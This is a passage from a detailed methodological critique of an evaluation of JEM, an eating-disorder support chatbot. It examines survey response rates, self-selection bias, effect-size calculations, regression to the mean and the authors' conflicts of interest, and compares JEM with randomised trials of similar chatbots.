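The comments probably understate the problems. In the main questionnaire, 18 people said they had not found what they were looking for, but only two comments mentioned this difficulty. The missing explanations would have been the most useful for improving JEM, because a low rating alone does not show whether a topic was absent, hard to find or poorly explained. Sharp first sorted the comments, and a co-author, Hao Hu, checked the sorting. The comments were at most 30 words long and their themes were plain, so another pair of researchers would probably have reached much the same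 totals.

### How many users answered

Dialogflow recorded 6,862 sessions in Australia and 1,332 in Canada during the evaluation period. The 122 questionnaires completed in Australia equal about 1.8% of the sessions there, and the 108 completed in Canada equal about 8.1%.

These percentages are based on sessions, so the share of users who answered may be different. If every Australian user had visited twice, for example, there would have been 3,431 users, and 122 questionnaires would represent 3.6% of them. Repeat submissions would lower the share, because fewer than 122 people would have answered. Sharp and colleagues could not correct for repeat visits or repeat submissions because the chat was anonymous.

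The session totals may also be slightly too high. Dialogflow counts active sessions hour by hour, so a conversation from 9.50 to 10.10 appears in two hourly counts. Google Cloud's *Analytics* warns that adding the hourly figures can give too large a total. Sharp and colleagues do not explain how they calculated their totals. The error is probably small, because most conversations seem to have been short. Dialogflow recorded an average of 5.7 interactions per session in Australia and 4.0 in Canada, where an interaction is roughly one typed message or button press.

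Four interactions are barely enough to enter an age, choose a topic and read something about it. Many people must have looked around briefly and left, perhaps without seeing the feedback option. The response rate was presumably higher than 1.8% among people who used JEM long enough to form an opinion, but there is no way to tell how much higher.

Sharp and colleagues reported a completion rate of 80.1%, meaning that about 287 people began the questionnaire and 230 finished it. They analysed only completed questionnaires, so the results exclude the 57 or so people who gave up. The completion rate covers only people who had already decided to take part, so it doesn't show what proportion of JEM's users answered the survey.

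Eysenbach (2004), in *Improving the Quality of Web Surveys*, recommends avoiding the term "response rate" for online surveys because researchers can calculate it in many ways. He separates the share of a website's visitors who open the survey, the share of those who agree to take part, and the share of those who finish. Only the last is available for JEM. Low coverage is normal for voluntary online surveys, and Eysenbach notes that fewer than one visitor in a thousand may open one. JEM's 1.8% therefore doesn't suggest that the researchers ran their survey badly, but it limits the conclusions they can draw from the scores.

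### Which way self-selection pushes the scores

The respondents chose to take part (self-selection), so they may differ from the users who did not. Because so few took part, the true average depends almost entirely on those who did not respond. If each Australian session were a different person, and those who did not respond would have given JEM a satisfaction rating of 60, the average across all users would be 60.3, even though the respondents' average was 76.1.

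Self-selection probably raised JEM's scores. People who disliked the chatbot, or found nothing useful in it, had good reason to leave before they reached the survey. Those who stayed to give feedback had usually got something out of the conversation, and some may have answered out of gratitude for a free service. None of the 230 respondents rated their satisfaction below 20. Almost any product open to the public thoroughly annoys a few people, so those users seem to be missing from the survey.

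Self-selection can also lower scores, because people with a complaint sometimes look for a feedback button. There is little sign that many did so here, since 92% of respondents had found their information and only three written themes out of 54 mentions were negative. The comparison between countries is slightly more reassuring. If only JEM's greatest fans had answered in Australia, where coverage was lower, Australian scores should have been higher than Canadian ones, but they were a little lower. This is a rough check, because people in the two countries may also differ in how often they return to the chatbot or how generously they rate it.

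Nobody can estimate the size of the bias from these data. Eysenbach points out that every biased sample is a representative sample of some other population. Here, the scores describe JEM users who choose to give feedback, and JEM is clearly popular among them. This is useful to know, especially because more than half of them suspected that they had an eating disorder, but the scores of 76 and 79 do not measure satisfaction among JEM's users in general.

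In the conclusions of the abstract they submitted in January 2026, Sharp and colleagues acknowledged that the findings came from a self-selected subset of users. The published abstract mentions this only in the methods, so a reader who skips to the conclusions will find high satisfaction and usability without that warning. The published version is more careful in another respect, because it no longer claims that JEM's content worked well across "diverse populations".

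### Intending to seek help and seeking it

About two-thirds of respondents (156 of 230) said they intended to seek further support, and another 29 said maybe. Twenty-six did not intend to, and 19 already had support. This appears to be the survey's most important result, since most people with an eating disorder never get treatment. Sharp and colleagues cautiously suggest that JEM could help people consider further support.

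However, people often do not act on such intentions. *Predictors of help-seeking behaviour in people with mental health problems* followed people in the community for three years. Of those with mental health problems, 84.7% said they would turn to a professional if they had a serious problem, but only 19.9% went on to look for help. Some may not have considered their problem serious, which would explain part of the difference.

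Research on eating disorders shows a similar gap. The review *Intersectionality in help-seeking for eating disorders* cites a survey in which 55.8% of people with a probable eating disorder intended to seek treatment, but only 12% had ever received any. *Help-seeking attitudes and behaviours among youth with eating disorders* covers a larger study of 16,396 people whose answers to an American charity's online screening test suggested they had or were at risk of an eating disorder. About a third said they would definitely or probably seek help. Two months later, 15.5% had started treatment.

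JEM's respondents were about twice as likely to express an intention as the people who took the American test, but that does not mean JEM is twice as persuasive. "Further support" can include a helpline or a talk with a friend, so it is easier to say yes to than treatment. The figure was even higher for Reach Out And Recover, an Australian online programme that encourages people with eating disorders to seek treatment. McLean, Caldwell and Roberton (2019), in *Abstracts from the 17th annual conference of the Australia & New Zealand Academy for Eating Disorders*, found that 82.6% of 200 users planned to seek treatment. People who look for information about eating disorders may be more inclined than others to seek help.

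Sharp and colleagues also did not ask what people had intended before they opened JEM. The researchers therefore could not distinguish people whom JEM had persuaded to seek support from those who had already decided to see a doctor and used the chatbot to prepare, since both would count as intending to seek support. Because the survey was anonymous, they also could not contact anyone later to find out what they had done.

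Researchers could learn more while keeping users anonymous. Users of Reach Out And Recover, for example, could download a personalised report to take to their doctor, and 52.9% did. Downloading the report is a concrete step, though it does not show that the user saw a doctor. In Canada, NEDIC could ask people who contact its helpline whether JEM had sent them there. Their answers would not prove that JEM had changed anyone's mind, but they would at least show how many people went from the chatbot to the helpline.

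### Ownership, funding and access to the data

Sharp declares in the paper that she owns and manages JEM, including its registered trademark. She also conceived the study, helped to analyse the data and wrote the first draft. Her business, Sharp AI Psychology, uses its *JEM® Chatbot* page to invite organisations elsewhere to get in touch if they want the chatbot for their region, so good results could help her find new clients. Her declaration does not cover whether NEDIC pays to use JEM.

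Two of the other authors, Sara Marini and Emily Tam, work at NEDIC. According to UHN, Marini is its technical and administrative coordinator and Tam is its resource development coordinator. They declare no conflict of interest, and the paper discloses their employer. But NEDIC adapted JEM, hosts it and promotes it, so its staff understandably want it to do well. The fourth author, Hu, is at Monash University, where researchers developed the chatbot.

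The researchers also declare that they received no financial support for the evaluation, which does not mean that JEM cost nothing to make. Monash Lens reports that grants from the AMP Foundation, the Bupa Health Foundation, the Cooperative Research Centres Association and Monash University had paid for KIT. Sharp also holds a research fellowship from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council from 2023 to 2028, according to the John Monash Foundation's *Prof Gemma Sharp*. The lack of dedicated funding helps explain why the researchers relied on a cheap online survey, since following people up or recruiting a comparison group costs money.

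None of this makes the figures wrong. Developers usually carry out the first evaluation of a new health product because they have access to its users and nobody else has much reason to do the work. Sharp is an editor at a sister journal, JMIR Mental Health, but other editors handled this paper and two outside reviewers read it. The survey's main weakness is that it heard only from the small group of users who responded through the feedback button, and an independent team using the same method would have had the same problem.

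Ownership matters more for the small decisions in a study, such as which questions to ask and which results to put first. An owner can make each decision in good faith and still give a more favourable account than an outsider would. The usual safeguard is to let other researchers examine the data, but Sharp and colleagues say the confidentiality conditions of their ethics approval prevent them from making the data public. Some caution is reasonable because the survey includes 13-year-olds and a few people in very small demographic groups, although a file containing only the satisfaction and SUS scores would be unlikely to identify anyone.

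NEDIC tells users that only Sharp has access to the questionnaire data and that she will delete it after five years. Until then, researchers would have to ask her whether teenagers were less satisfied than adults, or whether the 18 people who found no answer had anything in common.

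## Mood and body image ratings before and after four exercises

JEM offered a short survey with each of its ten exercises, and Sharp and colleagues received enough completed surveys to analyse four of the exercises. Average anxiety fell after all four in both countries. Confidence rose by more than a few points after only two, and happiness hardly changed.

### How people gave their ratings

Users who accepted the survey opened it on Qualtrics and rated themselves on seven sliders, known as visual analogue scales, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Four sliders covered mood (how happy, confident, anxious and depressed they felt), and three covered body image (how physically attractive they felt, and how satisfied they were with their body size and their body shape). They then did the exercise in JEM and returned to the survey to repeat the ratings. The survey had no "back" button,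 so they could not look up their first ratings, although after five minutes they may well have remembered some of them.

Users rated each feeling with a single slider, which is cruder than a full questionnaire, but few people would fill in two long questionnaires around such a short exercise. Earlier research cited by Sharp and colleagues found that single ratings of body satisfaction can detect short-term changes. The sliders could not measure changes in eating. Users also did not rate their feelings again an hour or a week later, so the ratings can't show whether any changes lasted. In the trial of ED ESSI, a gain in confidence faded within a month.

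Users completed 519 surveys about the four exercises, 266 in Australia and 253 in Canada. More than half were for "Managing unhelpful thoughts". Canada had about 19 surveys for every 100 sessions, compared with about four in Australia. One person could complete several surveys, so the number of respondents is unknown. The surveys had no questions about age or gender, so it is also unknown whether the respondents resembled the 230 people in the main survey, or whether the exercises suited teenagers better than adults. The paper does not describe any check that people did the exercise between the two sets of ratings.

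Sharp and colleagues analysed only the four exercises with at least 34 completed surveys, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a moderate average change. The paper gives no results for the other six. Because the rule was based on the number of surveys, it did not let the researchers pick the exercises with the best results. However, the four may be popular partly because people find them helpful, in which case the other six would do worse. All four use techniques from CBT or ACT, so the results do not cover mindful breathing.

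### Which ratings changed

The table shows the average change in points, with Australia first and Canada second. A change is in bold if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The interval is a range of values for the true average change that are reasonably compatible with the data, so excluding zero suggests that ratings did change.

| | Managing unhelpful thoughts | Managing emotions | Challenging beauty | Feeling worthy |
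|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed surveys | 146 / 130 | 34 / 44 | 50 / 40 | 36 / 39 |
| Anxious | **−9.1** / **−9.7** | **−9.4** / **−10.8** | **−11.7** / −7.6 | **−12.3** / −10.3 |
| Depressed | **−5.1** / **−5.5** | **−14.7** / **−16.5** | **−6.3** / −5.5 | −2.7 / −1.1 |
| Happy | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1.7 / +3.4 | +3.1 / +2.7 | +3.5 / +6.7 |
| Confident | **+3.4** / +2.5 | +1.8 / +3.7 | **+10.1** / **+7.0** | **+10.8** / **+13.8** |
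| Physically attractive | +1.0 / +0.1 | +1.3 / +1.9 | **+9.1** / **+7.6** | **+9.1** / **+11.7** |
| Satisfied with body size | **+2.6** / +1.7 | **+4.6** / **+5.0** | **+7.0** / +5.1 | **+7.9** / **+11.4** |
| Satisfied with body shape | **+2.4** / +1.5 | +1.7 / +1.6 | +5.3 / +4.5 | **+7.2** / **+9.5** |

All but one of the 56 averages improved. Average happiness fell by half a point among Canadians who did "Managing unhelpful thoughts".

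Respondents felt bad before the exercises. Across the eight groups, average anxiety ranged from 59 to 66, confidence from 14 to 26, and satisfaction with body size from 7 to 22. They still felt fairly bad afterwards, with average anxiety between 47 and 57 and confidence between 23 and 34. A ten-point drop in anxiety may be a relief, but Sharp and colleagues did not ask users how large a change they would notice.

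Anxiety fell by a similar amount after every exercise, but depression fell most after "Managing emotions". Confidence and feelings of attractiveness rose mainly after "Challenging beauty" and "Feeling worthy".

Happiness barely changed after "Managing unhelpful thoughts", a fairly firm result based on 276 surveys. The other groups were much smaller. For instance, happiness rose by 6.7 points among the Canadians who did "Feeling worthy", but 39 surveys are too few to tell whether that gain was real or noise. Sharp and colleagues suggest that happiness changed little because CBT and ACT aim to reduce distress rather than create good moods within minutes. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because confidence is also a good feeling and it rose by 7 to 14 points after two of the exercises.

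### What a Cohen's d of −0.78 means

Sharp and colleagues report every change as a Cohen's d as well as in points. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. This division lets researchers compare results from different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, though Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (2013).

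The largest change in Australia was in depression after the "Managing emotions" exercise. The average rating fell 14.7 points, from 48.8 to 34.1. The paper reports this as an effect size (d) of −0.78, where the minus sign indicates a decrease. For paired ratings, d can be calculated with different standard deviations, and the paper does not specify which one it used.

One candidate is the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, which measures how much people differ from each other. It was 29.9 before the exercise and 24.5 after it, an average of 27.2. Another is the standard deviation of the changes. Each person has a change of their own (one falls by 30 points, another by 5, a third rises by 4), and this second figure measures how much those changes vary. The two calculations are:

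- **Rating-based d:** −14.7 ÷ 27.2 = −0.54
- **Change-based d:** −14.7 ÷ (standard deviation of the changes), which gives −0.78 if that standard deviation is about 18.8

The paper does not report the standard deviation of the changes, but it is possible to check whether 18.8 is believable. Lakens gives the formula:

SD of changes = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations before and after, and r is the correlation between people's first and second ratings, which is 1 if the first rating predicts the second perfectly and 0 if it does not predict it at all. A value of 18.8 requires an r of about 0.78, which matches the d only by coincidence. *Effectiveness of Emotion‐Focused Therapy for Self‐Criticism* cites a median correlation of 0.59 across 811 studies, and ratings made a few minutes apart should correlate more strongly than most. The other versions of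 d that Lakens describes for paired ratings would be 0.6 at most. Sharp and colleagues also used SPSS, a statistics program that offers the standard deviation of the difference as one of three options for calculating d, according to Kent State University's *Paired Samples t Test*. The reported values are therefore very probably change-based.

Both versions are legitimate because they measure different things. The change-based d shows how consistently people changed. If every respondent's depression had fallen by between 14 and 16 points, this d would be enormous, even though their depression scores would still vary far more than the changes did. Researchers need this version to work out how many people a similar study should recruit. Lakens explains how it can also be converted into the share of people who improved. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of −0.78 implies that about 78% of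 respondents felt less depressed afterwards. For anxiety after "Managing unhelpful thoughts" in Australia, where d was −0.45, about two-thirds would have felt less anxious.

The rating-based d compares the size of the change with the ordinary differences between people. Randomised trials usually report something close to this version, because they compare two groups of different people and have no individual changes to divide by. Some statisticians regard the change-based d as an overestimate for this reason. Lakens defends it for questions about change within a person, but generally recommends reporting a version that readers can compare across studies, and always stating which version it is. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of word and colour associations, reports both where possible.

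The choice of standard deviation can change d greatly. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* includes a small practice dataset in which ten people react to words 17 milliseconds faster under one condition than another. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the differences, 17.7, gives a d of 0.96, while dividing it by the average standard deviation of the reaction times gives 0.31. Comparing JEM's −0.78 with a d of 0.5 from a randomised trial therefore wouldn't show that JEM worked better, because the two values use different standard deviations and the trial's also takes account of a comparison group.

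The change-based d is sometimes smaller than the rating-based one. Canadian confidence rose from 14.5 to 28.3 after "Feeling worthy", which the paper gives as a change-based d of 0.50, while the rating-based d is 0.68. Lakens explains that the change-based d is smaller when the correlation between ratings before and after is below 0.5, and here the correlation works out at only about 0.14. A person's confidence before the exercise barely predicted their confidence after it, so some people must have gained a lot and others little or nothing. On the rating-based measure, this gain would be the largest change in the study, slightly ahead of the Canadian fall in depression after "Managing emotions" (0.64). The published summary that changes ranged from "very small to large" therefore depends partly on the formula.

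### Could chance explain the results?

Four exercises, seven sliders and two countries make 56 comparisons. With that many, some apparent changes will occur by chance, a problem known as multiple testing. If no rating had truly changed, about 5% of the 95% confidence intervals, or roughly three of the 56, would still exclude zero.

Of the confidence intervals, 29 exclude zero, 18 in Australia and 11 in Canada. Another, for Canadian anxiety after "Challenging beauty", ends exactly at 0.00 in the published table. All 29 changes are improvements, whereas false alarms should be about equally likely to go in either direction. Each of the eight groups has at least two of these changes. This matters because the same people moved all seven sliders, so one unusual group could have produced several false alarms at once. Luck alone is a very poor explanation for the overall pattern.

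Individual results are less secure. Sharp and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing, arguing that the study was exploratory and a correction could hide real changes. The strictest common correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.09% here. To check a result against this threshold, Lakens's formula multiplies a change-based d by the square root of the number of surveys to get the statistic for an ordinary paired test. For Australian depression ratings after "Managing emotions", the statistic is 0.78 × √34, or about 4.5, which exceeds the required value of about 3.6.

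Four results pass: the fall in anxiety after "Managing unhelpful thoughts" and the fall in depression after "Managing emotions", each in both countries. The other 25 may well be real, since such a strict method misses many true changes. But there is only weak evidence for any particular gain in body satisfaction, such as the 2.4 points for body shape after "Managing unhelpful thoughts".

### Other reasons why people might have felt better

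Even a real change in ratings may not be due to the exercise. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* combined studies of psychological debriefing after trauma at work, in which people talk through the event soon afterwards. In before-and-after studies with no comparison group, symptoms fell by 1.78 standard deviations, a very large drop. In randomised trials, debriefed people did better than others by only 0.05 standard deviations, which is almost no difference. People often improve without treatment. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* reports that patients on waiting lists improved by an average of 0.37 standard deviations across 128 trials.

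Those studies generally cover far longer periods than JEM's few minutes, so participants had much more time to recover naturally. A trial would therefore not necessarily shrink JEM's results as much. Still, at least five things could have improved the ratings even if the content of the exercises had no effect.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, it occurs in blood pressure readings taken minutes apart, and without a comparison group it is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme. It probably affects JEM's ratings too. People look for a coping exercise when they feel worse than usual, so their first ratings will on average be worse than their usual ones.

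A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement could have happened without any help. The published figures for Australian depression and "Managing emotions" imply that a respondent who began 10 points higher than another ended, on average, about 6 points higher. Suppose that respondents' usual average was 30 (an invented figure), so that their starting average of 48.8 was about 19 points above it. If an unusually bad mood fades at the same rate, they would still have been about 12 points above their usual level at the second rating. That would account for about 7 of the 14.7 points. If their usual average was already 48.8, it would account for none. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, recommend trying a range of plausible averages when the true one is unknown, as it is here because the survey did not ask how people usually felt.

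Low starting scores add to the problem. Canadians who chose "Feeling worthy" initially rated their satisfaction with their body size at an average of 7.8 out of 100. Someone who starts at 3 has little room to go down, so even careless movements of the slider will tend to raise the average.

Moods also change for ordinary reasons. A teenager who opens JEM just after seeing an upsetting photograph may feel calmer five minutes later because the shock has worn off, or because reading anything at all was a distraction. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* describes a similar problem in a service for older people, who used hospitals less after joining. Some may have joined soon after a health crisis from which they would have recovered anyway.

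People also sometimes report worse feelings the first time they answer a question than they do later, for no apparent reason. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes four studies that found this for negative moods, along with some evidence against it. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found unexpected differences between first answers and answers a week later. This pattern would fit JEM's mood ratings rather well, since anxiety and depression fell while happiness did not change, but it would not explain why confidence rose.

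A person may feel better after an exercise because they expected it to help. The relief is real, but its source matters for judging JEM, because any activity with a hopeful title and an expert's name behind it could have the same effect. A comparison with a chatbot that gives advice on another subject, which Sharp, Torous and West recommended in 2023, would help to separate the effect of expectation from that of the exercises.

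Some people may move the slider to please the researchers, even if they feel no different. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* recounts how the psychologist Martin Orne noticed decades ago that participants work out what a researcher hopes to find and try to be a "good subject". JEM's respondents saw the same sliders before and after each coping exercise, so they could easily tell that the ratings were meant to show whether it helped.

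Recent evidence suggests that this effect is small online. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) ran a test quite similar to JEM's surveys in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. They asked 749 people to rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt towards a typical person who shared their politics, and to rate this again after watching images flash past too briefly to have much influence. The researchers told some participants that the images would increase warmth, others that they would reduce it, and the rest that they would do nothing. This changed what people thought the study was trying to show, but the average rating moved by less than 0.2 points in every group. From all three experiments, Woodley and colleagues conclude that the wish to please is unlikely to produce a d above 0.20. An earlier analysis that they cite, mostly of in-person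 studies, estimated a d of 0.21.

Of JEM's 29 clearer results, 26 have a d above 0.20, so users' wish to please probably does not explain most of them. The comparison is only approximate, because Woodley and colleagues studied experienced, paid survey-takers, who had no reason to feel grateful, and because attitudes to a political group are steadier than moods. Most of their participants also doubted that the images would affect people's feelings, whereas JEM's users presumably chose an exercise hoping it would work, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of expectation.

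Between 25% and 30% of those who began an exercise survey did not finish it. As in the main survey, the results leave these people out, and they may have liked the exercise less than those who stayed. Suppose 100 people began and the 72 who finished became 9 points less anxious on average. If the other 28 felt no change, the average fall for all 100 would be 6.5 points. To cancel the fall, those 28 would have had to become about 23 points more anxious on average, which seems unlikely. Dropout could therefore have exaggerated the benefit, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

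Dropout before the second rating is a more serious problem for detecting harm. Someone upset by "Challenging beauty" would be among the most likely to close the window, and the researchers would never receive their second rating. The paper does not report whether the people who left had started out feeling worse than the others.

### Does the uneven pattern rule these explanations out?

Sharp and colleagues accept that respondents' expectations and wish to please may have influenced the ratings, but they note that the changes differed between feelings and between exercises. If respondents had moved every slider toward improvement, happiness should have risen too, but it did not.

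Depression ratings fell by about 15 points after "Managing emotions" and by no more than 6.3 after any other exercise. Confidence ratings rose by at least 7 points after the exercises on beauty ideals and self-worth, and by less than 4 after the others. This is roughly the pattern to expect if each exercise taught what its title describes.

The exercise titles would also produce this pattern, because expectations differ between exercises just as the content does. Someone who has just chosen "Feeling worthy" knows which feelings should improve, and may expect to feel more confident without expecting to feel happier.

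The users also differed, because each of them chose which exercise to do. "Managing emotions" may attract people in a passing low mood, while "Feeling worthy" may attract people who have thought badly of themselves for years. This could be why depression ratings hardly changed after "Feeling worthy", although they started higher than for any other exercise, at about 60. That result counts against the simplest version of regression to the mean, in which the most extreme ratings should move furthest toward the average. Satisfaction with body size fits that version better, since it was lowest before "Feeling worthy" and rose most after it.

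The defence does not work for anxiety. The fall in anxiety was the study's most consistent finding, at between 7.6 and 12.3 points in all eight groups, even though the exercises taught different skills. Such similar results suggest a common cause, which makes the fall hard to credit to any particular technique. The cause could be something useful that the exercises share, such as a calm and friendly script, or it could be a few minutes' distraction or the end of a bad moment. The fall in depression after "Managing emotions" is better evidence that a particular exercise had an effect, because it was much larger than the falls after the other three.

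### Similar results in two countries

The Australian and Canadian results were very close, differing by at most 4.1 points across the 28 pairs of changes in the table. This makes it less likely that a local event or an unusual group of respondents produced the results, especially as the Canadian surveys came more than a year after the Australian ones.

Similar results in Australia and Canada do not show that the exercises worked. Users in both countries chose to take part, probably while upset, and used the same scripts and sliders, with no comparison group. If people tend to feel calmer five minutes after opening a chatbot, ratings would improve in both countries even if the exercises had no effect.

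The two groups' starting ratings were also surprisingly similar. Before "Managing emotions", the Australian and Canadian averages differed by no more than 1.3 points on any slider. Random samples of 34 and 44 people from the same population would typically differ by about three to five points. The similarity may be a coincidence. People who give a low rating on one slider tend to give low ratings on others, so close averages on several sliders are less remarkable than they would be if the ratings were independent. Sharp and colleagues do not discuss the similarity, and an outsider would need the raw data to investigate it.

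### From preprint to publication

Sharp and colleagues described their results much more cautiously in the version published in July than in the one they submitted on 7 January 2026. In the abstract of the preprint, which was released before peer review was complete, they wrote that in general each exercise "yielded significant reductions" in anxiety and depression, and concluded that JEM had "yielded improvements in mood and body image satisfaction". "Yielded" means that JEM caused these changes, which a study with no comparison group cannot show.

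The early abstract also left out two weaker results for anxiety. It gave a d of 0.37 to 0.53, but the full table in the published paper includes Canadian results of 0.32 and 0.27. These are the two whose intervals do not clearly exclude zero, so the range seems to have covered only the statistically significant results. The abstract's statement about depression, which it qualified with "in general", did not hold for "Feeling worthy", after which depression fell by less than three points in both countries.

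In the published abstract, Sharp and colleagues report "immediate within-session differences" among people who completed both sets of ratings. This wording is accurate and limits the finding to those people and the few minutes between their ratings. They also dropped the P values, which measure how surprising a result would be if nothing had changed, and replaced a stated interest in JEM's "impacts on users" with one in "user-reported outcomes". The journal's reviewers may have asked for some of these changes.

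The new abstract is more cautious but less informative. It reports that changes ranged from very small to large without naming the feelings that changed, so readers cannot learn that anxiety fell after every exercise or that happiness barely changed. The discussion section is clearer on both points. In it, Sharp and colleagues warn readers not to take the differences as evidence that the exercises caused an improvement or that any improvement lasted.

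## Randomised trials of similar chatbots

Nobody has tested JEM in a randomised trial, as Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, their trial of a different chatbot. The closest evidence comes from trials of other chatbots and of short body image exercises that people do without a chatbot.

These trials can avoid some of the problems with JEM's before-and-after ratings. Regression to the mean happens in both groups, so it largely cancels out when researchers compare them. Expectation is harder to remove, because if one group gets a new chatbot and the other gets nothing, only the first has a reason to expect improvement. The choice of comparison group therefore matters a great deal. In these trials, the comparison groups ranged from people who received nothing to people who received much the same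 information in another form.

### ED ESSI, for people on waiting lists

Sharp's group designed both ED ESSI and JEM. Both are rule-based chatbots that run on Google Dialogflow, but they have different purposes. ED ESSI is for people who have a referral for eating disorder treatment and are waiting for it to begin, and it leads them through a single session of about 30 minutes.

The session adapts one that psychologists give, based on enhanced CBT. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) describe its seven parts in *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*. After a welcome, the user thinks about reasons for change and answers questions about symptoms. Psychoeducation follows, and then a "formulation", a diagram of what keeps that person's disorder going. The session ends with information about regular eating and a small goal for the weeks ahead, such as eating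 breakfast every day.

The researchers recruited patients from outpatient psychology clinics around Australia between September 2023 and September 2024, excluding people at high medical or psychiatric risk. Of the 63 people who entered, 60 completed the study. Their average age was about 31. Thirty used ED ESSI, and the other 30 received links to public information sheets on the same main topics, which also took about half an hour to read. Everyone answered questionnaires at the start, after one month and after three months.

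The table shows average scores, with the ED ESSI group first and the information sheet group second. Higher scores are worse. The P value is for the difference in score change between the groups, and values below .05 are usually considered significant.

| | Start | 1 month | 3 months | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder symptoms (0–6) | 4.0 / 4.0 | 3.5 / 3.9 | 3.1 / 3.7 | .003 |
| Effect on daily life (0–48) | 33.6 / 34.7 | 27.9 / 33.9 | 23.6 / 29.6 | .008 |
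| Anxiety (0–42) | 16.8 / 17.8 | 13.1 / 17.3 | 11.6 / 16.0 | .040 |
| Depression (0–42) | 19.0 / 20.2 | 17.4 / 19.2 | 15.4 / 18.7 | .251 |
| Stress (0–42) | 21.6 / 22.2 | 20.0 / 22.2 | 18.8 / 20.5 | .575 |

Eating disorder symptoms, the main outcome, fell by 0.9 points among ED ESSI users and by 0.3 among people who got the information sheets. The 0.6-point difference at three months is equivalent to a d of about 0.5, based on the spread of scores between people. That effect is surprisingly large for half an hour with a scripted chatbot, and there are several reasons to be wary of it.

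About half of each group had started treatment within a month and were no longer waiting. By three months, more ED ESSI users had started than people in the other group, so treatment from psychologists may explain part of the later gap in symptoms. The one-month scores give a cleaner comparison because similar numbers had started treatment by then, 15 in one group and 14 in the other. The gap in symptoms at one month was 0.4 points, an effect size (d) of about 0.3.

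The depression result is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract lists depression among the outcomes on which ED ESSI did better than the information sheets, with a P value of .002, but that value is for the change within the ED ESSI group over three months. Depression fell by 3.6 points in that group and by 1.5 in the information-sheet group, and the test of whether those falls differed gave a P value of .251. The trial therefore did not show a difference between the groups, though 60 people may have been too few to detect one.

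The anxiety result does come from comparing the groups. But it was only just statistically significant, and anxiety was one of seven secondary outcomes, so the result could easily be due to chance.

ED ESSI also briefly raised users' confidence in their ability to change. They rated it at 4.9 out of 10 on average before the session and 6.5 just after. A month later the average had fallen to 5.3, so three-quarters of the gain had gone. At three months it was 5.8, which was not clearly different from the start. The rise in confidence after some of JEM's exercises may not last either, although JEM asked how confident people felt in general, not how confident they were in their ability to change.

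The information sheet group's confidence rose only from 5.0 before reading to 5.1 after. This mildly supports JEM's results, because it suggests that people do not automatically give higher ratings when asked the same question again. But these patients had not sought out a coping exercise at a bad moment, as many JEM users probably had, so their ratings were less likely to recover on their own.

### How far to trust the ED ESSI trial

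The trial's biggest weakness is that everybody knew which group each participant was in. A computer script assigned the groups, but the researchers did not conceal the allocation, so the person enrolling a participant could have known or influenced which group came next. A researcher might have steered a promising patient towards the chatbot, perhaps without noticing. There is no sign that this happened, and the two groups began with very similar symptoms and motivation.

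Participants were not blinded either, and they reported all the outcomes themselves. Sharp and colleagues tried to limit the effect of expectation by not telling participants which group the researchers thought would do better, but it would not have been hard to guess. Someone given a new interactive chatbot is likely to feel luckier than someone given links to public leaflets.

The researchers could check from log-ins that people had used ED ESSI, but they relied on the comparison group to confirm by email that they had finished the information sheets. They did not test what either group had learned. If some people in the comparison group only skimmed the sheets, part of the difference between the groups would come from doing half an hour's work rather than from using a chatbot. A chatbot could still be worth using for that reason, if it makes people more likely to finish the material. Sharp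 and colleagues recommend that a future trial use a sham chatbot that is equally engaging but has different content.

They also suggest that ED ESSI seemed to do better than the psychologist-led session they based it on. Its before-and-after effects were larger, with a d of 0.35 to 0.53 against 0.21 to 0.29 for the psychologists. But the two cannot be ranked from these figures, because the psychologists' study had 448 patients, no random assignment and a different follow-up period.

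In the trial, ED ESSI scored 83.8 on the System Usability Scale, a little below JEM's averages of 86.5 and 89.5. All 30 people in the chatbot group answered, whereas JEM's scores came from the small share of users who chose to open a survey. A similar chatbot scored nearly as well without this self-selection, which suggests that JEM really is easy to use. However, the 30 were willing study participants and may have been more patient than the average website visitor.

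### Getting people into treatment

Most people with an eating disorder never receive care, so the number who started treatment may matter more than any symptom score. By three months, 28 of the 30 ED ESSI users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the 30 people who got information sheets (P = .042). The groups were so small that if one fewer ED ESSI user had started treatment, the difference would not have been statistically significant (P of about .10 on the same test).

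The reasons people gave for not starting treatment raise further doubts. All 11 who had not started said they had been offered an appointment, and all 11 mentioned money. The clinics charged fees, which a chatbot can't lower. It might make a person more willing to pay them, and four of the nine people in the information sheet group also doubted their ability to recover, which neither of the two ED ESSI users mentioned. But the information sheet group may simply have included more people who were short of money. The published participant details include education but not income.

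The chatbot Alex is for people who, unlike ED ESSI's users, have not asked for treatment. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues tested it in *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use* (2024) with 205 people who had screened positive for an eating disorder and were not in treatment. According to Veeva's *Treatment Uptake Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, the participants were American adults who had taken a screening test on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association, a charity.

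The researchers wanted to know which parts of Alex made a difference, so they built it with four components that they could switch on or off:

- **Psychoeducation** corrected stereotypes about eating disorders, stressed how serious they are, and gave information about the user's own type, according to NIMH's *Chatbot encourages people with eating disorders to seek care*.
- **Motivational interviewing** is a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for change.
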